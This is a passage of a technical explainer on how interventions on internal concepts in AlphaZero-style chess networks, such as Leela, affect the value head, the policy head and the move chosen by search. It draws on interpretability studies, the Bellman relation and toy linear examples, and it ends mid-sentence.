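# How interventions on a concept inside an AlphaZero-style network affect its evaluation, its preferred move and the move it plays

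## How does an AlphaZero-style engine turn two network outputs into a move?

AlphaZero is a program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It starts with only the rules of the game and learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure runs the network on many positions that could arise from the current one, combines the results and chooses a move. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine with the same design. Much of the research on the inner workings of chess networks uses AlphaZero or Leela.

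Researchers often start with a concept that chess players have a name for, such as king safety, and ask whether the network represents it internally and whether that representation affects play. They usually test for an effect by changing the representation and observing the output. The change may shift the network's estimate of the result without changing its preferred move, or change the preferred move without shifting the estimate. The search may then enlarge or erase the difference.

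*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, an older kind of engine and the champion program of 2016, scored a quiet position. Its programmers had written a function for each feature of the position, including king safety. The engine multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the products, so a researcher could look up the weight for king safety. An AlphaZero-style network has no hand-written function or weight for king safety. Whatever it has learned about king safety is spread over thousands of numbers, and a researcher has to find it before studying what it does.

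### One trunk and two heads

The network passes a position through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives (the activations) into new ones. The layers that both outputs share form the trunk, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) calls the torso. The trunk in that paper has 20 blocks, and each block produces 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares. The last block's activations then go to two smaller sets of layers, the policy head and the value head, each with its own weights.

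The policy head assigns a probability to each move. In AlphaZero it covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. The search uses each move's probability as its prior, P. The move with the highest prior is the preferred move, the one the engine would play without search.

The value head outputs V, an estimate of the game's result. In AlphaZero, V is a single number between −1 and +1, where +1 means a certain win for the side to move and −1 means a certain loss.

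Leela's current networks are transformers, the type of network that also underlies language models, and they treat each square of the board as a token. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) study the same network, which has 15 layers, about 95 million parameters and 768 numbers per square. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a larger one, BT4, which has 1,024 numbers per square. According to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the general design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

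Leela's policy head scores a move by its starting square and its destination, and its value head returns three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. Search then uses the win probability minus the loss probability as V. Some information disappears in that subtraction. A position that is a dead draw and a position that is a coin toss between winning and losing both have V = 0. (There is also a third head, which predicts how many moves remain, but it plays only a small and optional part in the search.)

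Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared a shared trunk with separate networks for the two outputs in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. They used the same fixed set of self-play games for both. Sharing the trunk made the move predictions slightly less accurate but the predictions of the result more accurate, and it raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three times in four. The paper attributes part of the gain to more efficient computation and the larger part to a common representation that has to serve both purposes. This result concerns the trunk as a whole and doesn't show whether any particular feature in it matters to both heads.

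### What the heads learn to predict

The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. AlphaZero used 44 million of them for chess. Before each move, the program runs a search of 800 iterations and records the share of visits each legal move received. These visit shares, written π, are the target for the policy head. If a move took 600 of the 800 visits, its share is 0.75, and training pushes its prior towards 0.75. The target for the value head is the final result of the game, z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the viewpoint of the side to move. Every position in the game gets the same result apart from the sign.

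Training adjusts the whole network, trunk and heads together, to reduce a single loss:

(z − V)² − Σ π(a) · log P(a) + a penalty on large weights

The first term is the squared error of the value head. The second is a cross-entropy summed over the moves a, and it is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares. Leela uses the same scheme, training its policy head on visit shares and its value head on game results.

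So a prior of 0.6 means the network predicts that search would spend about 60% of its visits on that move, not that the move has a 60% chance of being best. V predicts the result of a game between two copies of the program playing with search, which may differ from the result under perfect play.

The formula also has no term that compares V with P. Any agreement between the two heads about a position comes from their shared trunk and from training targets taken from the same games, in which search had already used both outputs. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, caution that the value head is not equivalent to the value network in actor-critic methods, where value estimates directly train the policy. In AlphaZero, the value head can shape the policy's target only through search.

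### The search, step by step

Search builds a tree with the current position as its root and legal moves as its branches. For each move in the tree, the program stores its prior P, its visits (the number of times search has followed that move) and Q, the average of the values search has obtained from positions reached through that move.

Each iteration starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

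Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

The total is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. c is constant in AlphaGo Zero but grows slowly with the number of visits in Leela. A move that search has not yet tried has no Q, so the engine uses a stand-in value.

The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move gains visits and grows slowly as the search visits other moves, so the search may eventually return to even an unpromising move.

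The walk ends when it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated. The program then runs the network once on that position. The policy head gives priors for the position's moves, which guide later iterations that pass through it, and the value head gives V. If the game is already over, for instance by checkmate or stalemate, the program uses the exact result instead of running the network.

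The program then passes V back up the path to the root. At each move along the way, it adds one visit and averages the new value into Q. V is always from the viewpoint of the side to move, so its sign changes at every ply (one move by one player). This makes a position that is good for the opponent count against the move that led to it.

Suppose a root position has two moves, A and B, with nine visits so far and c = 1.25. The square root of the total visit count is 3.

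| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.25 × 0.6 × 3 / 6 = 0.375 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.25 × 0.4 × 3 / 5 = 0.30 | 0.50 |

The search follows B next because B's higher Q outweighs the larger bonus A gets from its higher prior. Suppose it then passes through one reply by the opponent and reaches a new position, where the value head returns V = −0.30. The root player is to move there, so a negative value is bad for that player. The opponent's reply receives +0.30 and B receives −0.30. B's Q falls from 0.20 to (4 × 0.20 − 0.30) / 5 = 0.10, so A and B now both have five visits and a Q of 0.10. A's higher prior gives it the higher score, about 0.50 against 0.36 for B, so the eleventh visit goes to A.

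The played move is the one with the most visits at the root when the search budget runs out. The budget is the number of positions, or nodes, that the search may evaluate. The played move may not have the highest Q, since one or two lucky evaluations can give a move a high average. In self-play, the engine instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, at least in the opening, and adds noise to the priors at the root to vary the games.

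AlphaZero's search averages evaluations over many positions, whereas Stockfish's uses minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best reply and lets a single evaluation determine the score of a whole line. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the network's largest errors up to the root, while errors tend to cancel in an average.

The balance between the rule's two terms also changes as search goes on. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the visit shares track the distribution that maximises the average Q minus a penalty for departing from the priors. The penalty's weight falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so what largely decides where search goes shifts from the priors after a handful of visits to the Q values after many thousands.

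On AlphaGo Zero's rating scale, the bare network reached 3,055 Elo by playing the move with the highest prior, while the full program reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A bare network can still be strong, and BT4 plays at grandmaster level using only its policy head.

### Why V does not rank the moves

V at the current position is one number for the whole position, so it doesn't show which move is best. Suppose White is to move with thirty legal moves, and a change inside the network lowers V from +0.4 to +0.1. White's estimated prospects are worse, but the change in V doesn't favor any of the thirty moves over the others.

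The search makes little use of the root's V either. The Q of a root move averages evaluations of positions reached after that move, so it excludes the evaluation of the root itself. The root's V therefore doesn't affect which moves the search visits, unless the engine uses it to set a placeholder value for untried moves.

The engine ranks moves using the priors at the root and V at the positions that follow. It could also rank them without the policy head, by making each legal move in turn, running the network on the resulting position, reversing the sign of V and choosing the move with the highest result. This takes one run of the network per legal move, each on a different position from the current one. An experimenter who alters the network only while it processes the current position therefore does not change any of those evaluations.

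### Finding a concept and changing it

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example is a function that returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For king safety, they used the difference between Stockfish 8's scores for how secure each side's king is. The definition doesn't refer to the network, so whether the network has anything that corresponds to the function is an empirical question.

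A probe is the standard tool for testing whether a layer holds information about a concept. The researcher collects the layer's activations for many positions (100,000 in the case of king safety) and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the concept's score from them. If the probe predicts well on new positions, and better than a probe on the raw board input does, the layer holds information about king safety in an accessible form. The probe's weights form a vector in activation space that can serve as a concept direction, because positions whose activations lie further along it tend to have safer kings. McGrath and colleagues state that probing finds correlation and not causation, since a layer may carry information that no later layer uses.

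Another way to find a concept's direction is to start from the moves, as Sandmann and colleagues do. For each legal move, they compute how much it changes Stockfish's score for the concept, then average these changes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. They calculate which small change to the activations would raise that average most, and average that change over many positions. For king safety, the resulting vector points towards a policy that favours moves with a given effect on king safety. This is not quite the same as a direction along which kings are safer, so two vectors labelled "king safety" can differ.

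Researchers test causation with interventions. They change activations while the network is processing a position, then let the remaining layers run from there.

Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations, and the size of that multiple is the steering strength. With a king-safety direction, a positive multiple should make the later layers respond as if the king were safer, and a negative multiple as if it were more exposed. Sandmann and colleagues scaled their directions to the average size of the layer's activations and tried both positive and negative multiples, with strengths from 0.25 to 1.5.

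Ablation removes part of the network's computation, for example by deleting the part of the activations that lies along the king-safety direction or by setting a component's output to zero. It can be very local. In Leela, each attention weight governs how much information one square's representation takes from another's, and Jenner and colleagues set a single such weight to zero.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. For example, one position might have White's king behind three pawns, and a second might be identical except that one of those pawns is missing. The researcher runs the network on both, then reruns it on the first position, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the second. If the output moves towards that of the weakened position, those activations carried information that affects the output. Unlike steering,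 patching needs no concept direction, but its result reflects everything the missing pawn changed at that square, not just king safety.

### Four places to measure an effect

The output in which a researcher measures the effect of an intervention is the readout.

The change in V is the most direct measure of an intervention's effect on the value head. Measuring it requires one run of the network with the intervention and one without. For Leela, the win, draw and loss probabilities are also worth recording, since they can change while V does not.

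The corresponding readout for the policy head is the change in a move's log-odds. A move with probability p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale makes changes to likely and unlikely moves comparable. For example, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 1% to 2.7% are both about one unit. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined, zeroing a single attention weight cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log-odds. That is a large effect by this measure, but the winning move was not the network's first choice before or after the intervention.

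A change of preferred move is a cruder, yes-or-no measure that depends on how close the moves' priors were. A small change in log-odds can swap the order of two moves with priors of 0.41 and 0.39, but the same change won't displace a move with a prior of 0.95.

The change of played move is the only one of the four that requires a search, and it depends on the search budget. With a budget of one node, Leela plays the policy's top move, so the preferred move and the played move are the same. With more nodes, the two can differ because the search also uses the values of later positions. Researchers who report a result about the played move therefore need to state the search budget and whether the intervention acted only on the root position or on every position the search evaluated.

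## How far do the two heads agree when nobody intervenes?

The two heads may disagree about a position even without an intervention. A researcher who finds that an intervention shifts V but not the preferred move, or the reverse, needs to know how closely the two outputs normally agree. The most detailed figures come from Sandmann and colleagues, who ran both of Leela's heads on thousands of chess puzzles that the network gets wrong even though one of its earlier layers has the right answer.

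### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the policy head to every layer of the trunk, not just the last. To read layer 8, for example, they zeroed out everything that later layers would add, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result for all 64 squares to the policy head. This gives a probability for each move at each layer. The early readings are weak but not meaningless. In a tournament where each layer's policy played its top move, the rating rose from 351 for the raw input to 1,670 for the next-to-last layer and 2,268 for the complete network.

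A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution is the top move at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. One example is the puzzle mentioned earlier in which a queen capture forces mate in two. The capture's probability is 88.3% two layers before the end, 30.6% one layer before the end and 5.8% in the final output, where the top move is a queen retreat.

To collect such cases, Sandmann and colleagues started from about 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess. They kept those with a winning line of at least three moves, counting both sides. The first move had to be hard to find and the opponent's reply easy to foresee, meaning that a weaker network gave the first move a probability below 5% and the reply a probability above 70%. For the forgotten set, they also required the full network to give more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played,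 so that it could finish the winning line if someone else started it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same basic filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the player gives up material along the way, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, and steering against that preference recovers most of the solutions.

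An intermediate layer might also rank the right move first by chance, and the network might then drop it for good reason. Two findings count against this as a general explanation. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top move after the network's last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step displaces it. To look for signs that the network uses later moves of the winning line, the researchers also patched the destination square of the line's third move. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they tested, this lowered the solution's log-odds further than 95% of patches to random squares did.

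It is less clear how often the intermediate answer depends on this look-ahead. Among 2,068 puzzles where the look-ahead appeared and the solution ranked first at the next-to-last layer, cutting one attention weight that carries the information displaced the solution from first place in 29.9%. Cutting all the other weights in the same head did so in 9.8%. Sandmann and colleagues treat the first figure as a lower bound because the information can travel by other routes. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran these causal tests on only one network.

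### The value head before and after the solution

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a higher win probability after the solution than after the network's preferred move. This looks like a simple disagreement between the heads, with the value head right and the policy head wrong.

At the puzzle position itself, however, the value head also misses the win, giving mean probabilities of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the solution is played, the mean win probability rises to 75.6%. For solved puzzles, it rises from 63.0% to 88.6%.

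These results are compatible because they come from different inputs. The policy head chooses a move from the puzzle position. The 97.0% figure comes from running the network on two later positions, one after the solution and one after the preferred move, and comparing the value head's outputs. In the first, the player has already made the sacrifice, so the network doesn't have to find it. When both heads receive the puzzle position, they largely agree. The policy head gives the winning move a low probability, and the value head's estimated chance of a win is also low.

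### The Bellman relation

The Bellman equation, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, makes this agreement measurable. Suppose a player chooses each move m in position s with probability P(m). The expected result from s is then the average of the expected results after each move, weighted by those probabilities:

V(s) = Σ P(m) · V(s after m)

All values are from the viewpoint of the player to move in s. If a player has a 20% chance of choosing a move that wins 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of choosing one that wins 10% of the time, the overall chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A value head that returned 26% would be consistent with the policy even though a much better move was available. This is because the value depends on the probabilities of all the moves, while only the most probable move determines whether the network solves the puzzle.

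Sandmann and colleagues computed the right-hand side by running the network on the position that each legal move leads to. They compared the result with the value head's direct output.

| Puzzles | Estimate | Win | Draw | Loss | V (win − loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Direct | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | −0.15 |
| Forgotten | Expanded over moves | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% | −0.18 |
| Solved | Direct | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | +0.48 |
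| Solved | Expanded over moves | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% | +0.54 |

The two win probabilities differ by only 1.4 percentage points on forgotten puzzles, but on solved puzzles the direct estimate's is 7.4 points too low. The direct estimate's draw probability is higher in both sets, by 6.2 points on forgotten puzzles and 8.0 on solved ones.

The researchers also divided the 23.0% among groups of moves, using Stockfish to judge the moves other than the solution. Each group's contribution is the policy's total probability for its moves multiplied by the average win probability after them.

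| Moves | Policy probability | Win probability afterwards | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 |
| Another winning move | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3 |
| Slight edge for the player | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1 |
| Roughly equal | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3 |
| Slight edge for the opponent | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6 |
| Losing | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 |

The winning move accounts for more than half of the total, although the policy gives it a probability of only about one in six. The value head's 21.6% is therefore about what one would expect from a player who finds the winning move one time in six, and it need not mean that the value head detects a win that the policy head misses.

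### Why the relation holds only roughly

The training loss doesn't enforce the Bellman relation. If the value head predicted results perfectly, the relation would still hold, but with each move weighted by its probability of being played in the training games. Search chose the moves in those games, so the policy head's priors can replace those probabilities only where they predict search well.

On forgotten puzzles, the priors predict the search's visits badly. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on these positions, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution. Using those visit shares in place of the priors would give an expanded win probability of roughly 70%, compared with the value head's 21.6%. Both heads therefore underrate a win at the puzzle position that search would find. The researchers think these positions most likely never occurred in training,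 so neither head could learn the right answer for them.

The close match on forgotten puzzles is also an average, and individual positions can differ widely from it. Sandmann and colleagues publish full move probabilities for six of these puzzles. Under the Bellman relation, the direct estimate should be at least the solution's prior multiplied by the win probability after the solution is played, since other moves can only add to that product. In all six puzzles, the direct estimate is below this minimum.

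| Solution | Prior | Win probability afterwards | Product | Direct win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, mate in two | 5.8% | 99.8% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Rook takes g7, wins the queen | 31.6% | 99.5% | 31.5% | 20.0% |
| Pawn to g5, wins the queen | 11.2% | 98.3% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| Queen takes c8, back-rank mate | 28.7% | 100.0% | 28.7% | 12.3% |
| Rook takes g4, wins material | 12.1% | 97.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
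| Queen takes b1, mate in two | 36.0% | 99.3% | 35.7% | 8.3% |

In the last puzzle, the policy head ranks the winning move a close second, at 36.0% against 36.1% for a pawn move, while the value head puts the chance of a win at only 8.3%. These six puzzles are illustrations and may be unusually extreme, but they show that the heads can disagree by more than 25 points on one position without any intervention. An experiment on a single position therefore needs the unmodified network's gap as its baseline.

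### What the relation predicts for an intervention

The Bellman relation also gives a rough estimate of how much V should change when the policy does. On forgotten puzzles, the average win probability is about 12% after moves other than the solution and 76% after the solution. Suppose an intervention at the puzzle position shifts 30 points of policy probability to the solution, taken from the other moves in proportion to their probabilities. The expanded win probability should then rise by about 19 points. If the value head's direct estimate stayed at 21.6%, the intervention would have made the two heads disagree.

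An unchanged V is less informative when the intervention switches the network's preference between two moves of equal value. If both lead to positions with a 50% chance of winning, the weighted average is the same whichever one the network prefers, so under the relation V should stay constant even though the preferred move changes.

In the opposite case, where V falls and the policy stays the same, whether the relation holds depends on where the researcher intervenes. If the intervention applies only to the current position, the values of the later positions and their weighted average stay fixed, so a fall in V breaks the relation. If the researcher makes the same change in every position the network evaluates, the later values may fall too, and V can fall with them without breaking the relation.

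### An earlier measure of disagreement

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) proposed a single score for what they called policy-value misalignment. They trained small AlphaZero networks on Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the researchers could check the value head against the true result.

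Their score compares two sets of move probabilities. The first, π_p, consists of the visit shares from search. The second, π_v, comes from the value head's output v for the position after each move, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

π_v(a) = exp(v after a) / Σ exp(v after b)

The sum runs over all legal moves b. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_v to π_p, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

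D(π_p ‖ π_v) = Σ π_p(a) · log(π_p(a) / π_v(a))

The score is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. π_p is the outcome of search, not the policy head's prior, so the value head has already influenced it. Grupen and colleagues nevertheless describe the score as a comparison of the network's policy and value predictions. The score also doesn't use the value head's output for the current position, so it can't detect the kind of gap that appears in the six chess puzzles.

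The score can be above zero even when the heads don't contradict each other. Suppose one of four legal moves wins, the other three lose, and the value head returns exactly +1 and −1 from the mover's viewpoint. The softmax gives the winning move only 71%, so if search puts all its visits on that move, the score is 0.34 (with natural logarithms). With seven legal moves, as at the start of a Connect Four game, the same calculation gives 0.59. If two moves are equally good and search settles on one of them, the score is 0.69.

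Tic-Tac-Toe has few enough positions that Grupen and colleagues could test every legal one. The trained program played optimally with search, yet on about 4% of positions its value head's output was close to the opposite of the true value. In one position the two heads contradicted each other, with the policy picking a winning move while the value head predicted a loss for the same player. The errors were largest on positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen (2023) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, that the policy network was far from optimal without search.

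Grupen and colleagues then changed the training so that the program sometimes chose its moves from π_v instead of π_p. This cut the average misalignment score in Tic-Tac-Toe by about half. Another version, trained on games that started from random positions, made almost no large value errors but had a higher misalignment score than the ordinary program. They conclude that an accurate value head can still be inconsistent with the policy. The softmax could also explain this result, since even a perfect value head can produce a high score.

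For the larger games, the researchers looked for positions where the value head was likely to fail. They had the program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move that search ranked lowest, and kept the endgame positions where the squared value error was above 1 (the maximum is 4). On 10,241 such positions in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, the mean misalignment score was 1.41. It fell to 0.327 with the changed move choice and extra training on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions. On 52,768 positions in Connect Four, it fell from 0.975 to 0.425. These scores describe how the heads differ where the value head is already wrong, so they don't give a normal rate of disagreement for either game.

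## Why can one internal change reach one head and not the other?

The policy head and the value head receive the same trunk activations, but each has its own weights. How much a change to the activations affects each head's output depends on that head's weights. An intervention on a network that is working normally can therefore lower V sharply without changing any move's probability, or reorder the moves without changing V.

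### What a small push does

The trunk's final activations can be written as a list of numbers, h. In BT4, h has 65,536 entries, 1,024 for each of the 64 squares. An intervention adds a second list of the same length, d, so the heads receive h + d.

If the push is small, V changes by roughly the sum, over all entries, of the push to that entry times V's sensitivity to it. These sensitivities make up the gradient of V, so

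change in V ≈ grad(V) · d

The product is largest when the push points along the gradient and zero when the two are at right angles.

The policy head computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every move. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b). The sum is the same for every move, so it drops out when one probability is divided by another, which leaves ln(P(a) / P(b)) = z_a − z_b. The network's preference for move a over move b therefore changes by

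change in ln(P(a) / P(b)) ≈ (grad(z_a) − grad(z_b)) · d

If a push raises every logit by the same amount, c, every exponential in the softmax is multiplied by exp(c). These factors cancel, so the probabilities stay the same, however large c is. A push that changes only the logits of illegal moves has no effect either, because the engine masks those moves out before search uses the probabilities, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains.

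This gives three kinds of direction. A value-only direction changes V but none of the differences between the logits of legal moves. A policy-only direction changes at least one of those differences but not V. A shared direction changes V and at least one of those differences.

In a position with 30 legal moves, 29 logit differences determine the whole policy, and the value V adds one more quantity. These 30 quantities have 30 gradients in a space of 65,536 dimensions, so at least 65,506 independent directions change neither output to first order. A random push lies mostly in the space these directions span, since its cosine with any given gradient is typically about 1/256. Some directions change only the value, unless grad(V) is a weighted sum of the 29 logit-difference gradients, and some change only the policy, unless all 29 are multiples of grad(V). Counting dimensions doesn't show which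 outputs a king-safety direction changes, and the answer can differ between positions because the gradients do.

### A trunk with three numbers

A toy network makes the cases concrete. Its trunk outputs three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and there are two legal moves, A and B. The heads compute

V = 0.3·h₁ + 0.2·h₃

z_A = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

z_B = h₁ − h₂

The difference between the logits is 2·h₂ + h₃, so h₁ does not affect the choice of move even though it appears in both logits. The starting values are h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.2 and h₃ = 0.

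| Push | V | z_A | z_B | P(A) | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% | A |
| h₁ down by 1 (value-only) | 0.00 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 60% | A |
| h₂ down by 0.5 (policy-only) | 0.30 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 35% | B |
| h₃ down by 1 (shared) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 35% | B |

In chess, h₁ might stand for an extra rook that the player keeps whichever move comes next. The rook improves the player's prospects without favoring either move.

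Lowering h₃ by 1 while raising h₂ by 0.5 reduces V to 0.10 and leaves P(A) at 60%, so a push that affects both heads and a push that affects only the policy can combine into one that affects only the value. A concept direction fitted to data is likely to be a mixture like this, and a small error in the fit can change which outputs respond.

The size of the change also matters. If h₃ falls by only 0.3, V drops to 0.24 and P(A) to 52%, but A is still the preferred move. Anyone who recorded only V and the preferred move would mistake this shared direction for one that affects only the value head.

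An effect can similarly fail to show in V when the result is nearly certain. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives an example in which BT4 evaluates an endgame where one of White's 24 legal moves is mate. The value head's uncertainty is equivalent to giving about 99.9% to one result and 0.1% to another. The policy head gives 68.7% to the mating move and 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate.

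Suppose a push lowers the win logit by one unit and also moves the policy one unit from the mate towards the check. The gap between the two moves is 0.95 units, so the preferred move changes from the mate to the check. If the remaining 0.1% is for a draw, V falls from 0.999 to 0.997. In a position with equal chances of a win and a draw, the same change to the win logit would lower V from 0.50 to 0.27. The log-odds of a win fall by one unit in both positions, so they are a better measure than V for comparing the two heads.

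### How far the linear picture holds

The best evidence on this comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which breaks each attention and feed-forward step in BT4 into 16,384 features. These are directions in activation space, and only 30 are active on any given square. One experiment took ten features in each of 100 random positions and added between −2 and +2 times each feature's own contribution, where −1 removes it. The top move's probability changed almost linearly with the multiple added, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96.

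One feature is a small part of a layer's activations, though, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough range. Concept steering can change the activations much more. The strongest changes Sandmann and colleagues tried were larger than the layer's average activations, and at that strength the gradients give at best a rough estimate of the effect. The experiment on BT4 also measured only the policy, so it doesn't show how close to linear the effect on V is.

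### How Leela's heads use the board

The toy heads use arbitrary weights. The structure of real heads makes some pushes affect only the value or only the policy, almost by design, but that structure differs between versions of Leela.

Leela's older networks were convolutional, so each layer combined a square's numbers with those of its neighbors. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology*, their policy head applied two more convolutions and then picked out one number per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 release v0.29.0* (2022) announced support for the attention policy head, a different design that the recent transformers use.

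This head computes two vectors for each square, a query q for moves that start there and a key k for moves that end there. The logit of a move from square s to square t is

z(s→t) = q_s · k_t / √D

where D is the length of the vectors. In a network with 1,024 numbers per square, √D is 32. The result is a 64 × 64 table covering every pair of squares, with a small correction for the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. Castling counts as a king move of two squares.

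Value heads vary more than policy heads. Monroe and colleagues describe one that averages the activations over all 64 squares, normalizes the result, and passes it through a layer of 128 units to get the logits for a win, a draw and a loss. Two years earlier, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) described the same kind of policy head, but a value head that reduces each square to 32 numbers, joins these into a list of 2,048, and feeds it to 128 units. Joining the squares in this way, called flattening, gives each square its own weights, whereas averaging treats all squares alike. The older convolutional value head also uses 32 numbers per square and doesn't average across squares.

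Miłosz and colleagues state that BT4's value head averages. They also report that BT4 matches the 191-million-parameter network of Monroe and colleagues in every published dimension, which supports this. But the flattening design comes from the same lead author and engine project, so it is worth checking which design a particular downloaded network uses, and this is easy to do from the weights. In a network of BT4's width, the value head's 128-unit layer has 1,024 inputs if the head averages and 2,048 if it flattens.

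Jenner et al. and Sandmann et al. studied a smaller network, which needs the same check because a calculation that assumes averaging may not apply to it.

### One square or all 64

Adding a vector to every square affects the heads very differently from adding the same vector to just one.

A value head that averages over the board's squares weakens a change made on only one of them. Adding a vector to e4 alone moves the average by 1/64 of that vector, while adding it to every square moves the average by the full amount. If the full-board change lowers V by 0.32, the change on e4 lowers it by about 0.005. Part of the difference is that the full-board change is larger overall, but it still has eight times the effect when both changes have the same total length.

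A push that sums to zero over the board also has no effect on the averaging head. For example, adding a vector to e4 and subtracting it from c6 leaves the average, and therefore V, unchanged at any strength. Such pushes span 64,512 of BT4's 65,536 dimensions, or 63 out of every 64. A random push usually has some component outside those dimensions, so it shifts the average a little and can change V.

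The attention policy head doesn't dilute the change in this way. An intervention on e4 acts at full strength on the logits of moves that start or end on that square. The other logits stay the same, so those moves keep their odds relative to one another, although their probabilities may shift because all the probabilities must sum to one.

Squares that no legal move starts from or ends on have no influence on the policy. In chess's starting position, White's 20 legal moves involve only 26 squares, which don't include the king's square, e1. A push on e1 after the last layer therefore cannot change any prior, even if it changes how the network represents the king. V can still change, slightly if the value head averages over the squares and possibly a lot if it flattens them.

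A push on all 64 squares takes a little algebra. It adds some vector u to every query and some vector w to every key. Ignoring the division by √D, the new logit is

(q_s + u) · (k_t + w) = q_s · k_t + u · k_t + q_s · w + u · w

The last term is the same for every move, so it cancels in the softmax. The term u · k_t depends only on the destination, and q_s · w depends only on the starting square, so the push gives each destination and each starting square a bonus or a penalty.

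If the bonuses are equal across the legal moves, the policy doesn't change and the push is value-only. Suppose instead that every destination gets a bonus of 0.5 except g7, which gets 0.9, and that the starting squares all get the same. Moves to g7 then gain 0.4 relative to all the others, and their odds against any other move rise by a factor of about 1.5. (Monroe and Chalmers put a nonlinear layer before the queries and keys, so in their version the added vectors vary somewhat from square to square.)

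| Push after the last layer | Averaging value head | Flattening value head | Attention policy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added to one square | 1/64 of the full-board effect, to first order | Depends on that square's weights | Changes only moves that start or end there |
| Same vector added to all squares | Full effect | 64 effects that may add up or cancel | A bonus per starting square and per destination; equal bonuses cancel |
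| Vector added to one square and subtracted from another | No effect | Usually some effect | Changes moves that touch either square |

Steering a concept across the whole board and patching it on one square can suggest opposite conclusions about its effect. If the value head averages over squares, the whole-board experiment is more likely to show an effect on V, and the one-square experiment is more likely to show an effect on the moves, regardless of the concept being tested.

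### Signs of this structure in trained networks

The algebra shows which internal changes can leave a head's output unchanged, but not whether trained networks actually keep value information separate from move information. The evidence on that question comes from two networks.

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program based on AlphaGo Zero's design, and is a different program from Leela Chess Zero. Its trunk produces 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points. The value head combines these into a single number per point, then gives each point its own weight. The points that raise the evaluation form a checkerboard-like pattern, and the points that lower it form a similar pattern one column over. Adding the same amount to every point's number would affect both patterns, so the effects should at least partly cancel. Adding to one pattern and subtracting from the other should change the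 evaluation much more.

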